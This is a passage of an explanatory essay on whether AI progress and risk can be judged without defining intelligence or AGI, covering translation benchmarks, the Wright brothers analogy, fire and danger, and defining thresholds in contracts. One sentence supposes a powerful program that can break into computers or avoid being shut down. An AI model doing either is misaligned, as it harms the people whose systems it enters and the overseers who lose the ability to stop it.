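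Whether a program translates as well as a human also depends on the rules for judging. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that human translations were in the winning group for seven of 11 language pairs in the 2024 contest. Kim and colleagues reviewed three of those pairs, and a program came first in each. Both results can be true because a translation can be in the winning group without coming first, and "as good as a human translator" could refer to either standard.

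A profile is harder to put in a headline than a single number, and it misses anything nobody thought to test. A company can also choose abilities that make its product look good. But readers can see which abilities a profile includes and argue about them, which is difficult when they have only a total.

### Flight, fire and progress without a definition

Some AI researchers think we don't need to define intelligence to see what is happening. Vastola describes a talk in which Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the inventors of the diffusion models behind many image generators, compared AI with early aircraft. Between 1903 and 1905, the Wright brothers went from flying tens or hundreds of feet to staying up for tens of minutes and covering tens of miles. People could object that the machines didn't really fly, since they were clumsy, dangerous and much worse than birds at controlling their movements,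 but the Wrights never had to settle that question. About ten years later, aeroplanes played a major part in a world war.

Sohl-Dickstein is right that we can often see progress without a definition. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, so it was an improvement on that test however we define intelligence. Progress in flight was easier for the Wrights to see, because distance and time in the air were simple to measure and nearly everyone agreed that more of both was better. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a curve showing intelligence growing exponentially needs an axis on which to rank every level of intelligence, and anyone who draws that curve needs to say what the axis measures.

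It can also be unclear what progress is leading to. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus, whom Oldenburg and colleagues quote, compared some claims about AI to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had taken a step towards landing on the moon. The monkey gets measurably higher, but climbing better won't take it to the moon. The comparison suits claims about a program that only plays chess. It is much less apt now that single programs can translate, write software and solve mathematical problems, but it is still a good reason not to assume that one kind of improvement will lead to every other.

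Vastola finds the flight argument reasonable but thinks a rough definition is still worth seeking, because the attempt makes people say what they care about. He argues against thresholds because nobody knows where to put them and we can usually measure degrees of performance instead. Even winning a video game, which seems all or nothing, becomes a matter of degree if we measure how often a player wins.

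In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply a similar argument to danger, writing that people caught in a forest fire burn whether or not they understand the chemistry. People also made fire long before they understood combustion, so the lack of a definition doesn't stop anyone from building intelligent machines. They add that humans won 77 Nobel Prizes in chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees won none, so the word "intelligence" refers to something real even if it is hard to define.

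This comparison is a good answer to the claim that a machine can't be dangerous until philosophers agree on what intelligence is. It doesn't show that advanced AI will be disastrous, which Yudkowsky and Soares argue for separately. But it does suggest studying particular dangers. Just as a firefighter needs to know the wind direction and what is burning, someone worried about a powerful program needs to know whether it can break into computers or avoid being shut down. Neither question depends on whether the program matches the median human, since it could be dangerously good at one thing and bad at most others.

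### When a rule needs a line

People who write rules sometimes have to set a threshold. A building code has to set a minimum time for a fire door to resist flames, even though a door that lasts a minute less is almost as good. A contract or regulation that takes effect when AI reaches human level also needs a threshold, and where it falls depends on how human level is defined.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* illustrates this by testing the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim against five families of definition and one position that rejects yes-or-no verdicts. The claim was supported only under definitions based on task performance, not under those based on levels of ability, psychological tests or how efficiently a system learns new skills. It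 could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that the systems could replace workers. People who sign a contract that says "AGI" without defining it would risk the same disagreement over whether a system qualifies. One person did all the scoring, so other judges might reach different verdicts.

The paper argues only about claims that depend on the label "AGI", and accepts that research on the behaviour and risks of AI systems can proceed without the label. This removes most of the conflict with Yudkowsky and Soares, because someone can recognise a dangerous program without defining AGI. A judge enforcing a contract that mentions AGI, however, has to decide what the word means there.

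Medicine shows how a profession can draw such a line. When new technology let doctors keep bodies functioning after the brain had stopped, they argued for decades about when a patient was dead. They eventually chose the death of the whole brain as the criterion, because irreversibility mattered most for their purposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they decided on this criterion rather than discovering it, since the facts about the patients had not changed. Hospitals could use it without waiting for biologists to define life.

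A rule about AI can work in the same way if the people writing it first decide what it is for. Without mentioning intelligence, a clinic's contract with a software company could allow no more than two serious mistakes per hundred letters, and specify who will judge the letters and how many they will judge. Microsoft and OpenAI likewise replaced their clause about AGI with fixed dates.

If a rule still uses the word, someone has to define it, and that person may gain from the definition they choose. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* therefore recommends checking who wrote a definition, who profits from the result of applying it, who verifies that result and who may change the threshold later. A company that sells a system has an interest in all four answers.
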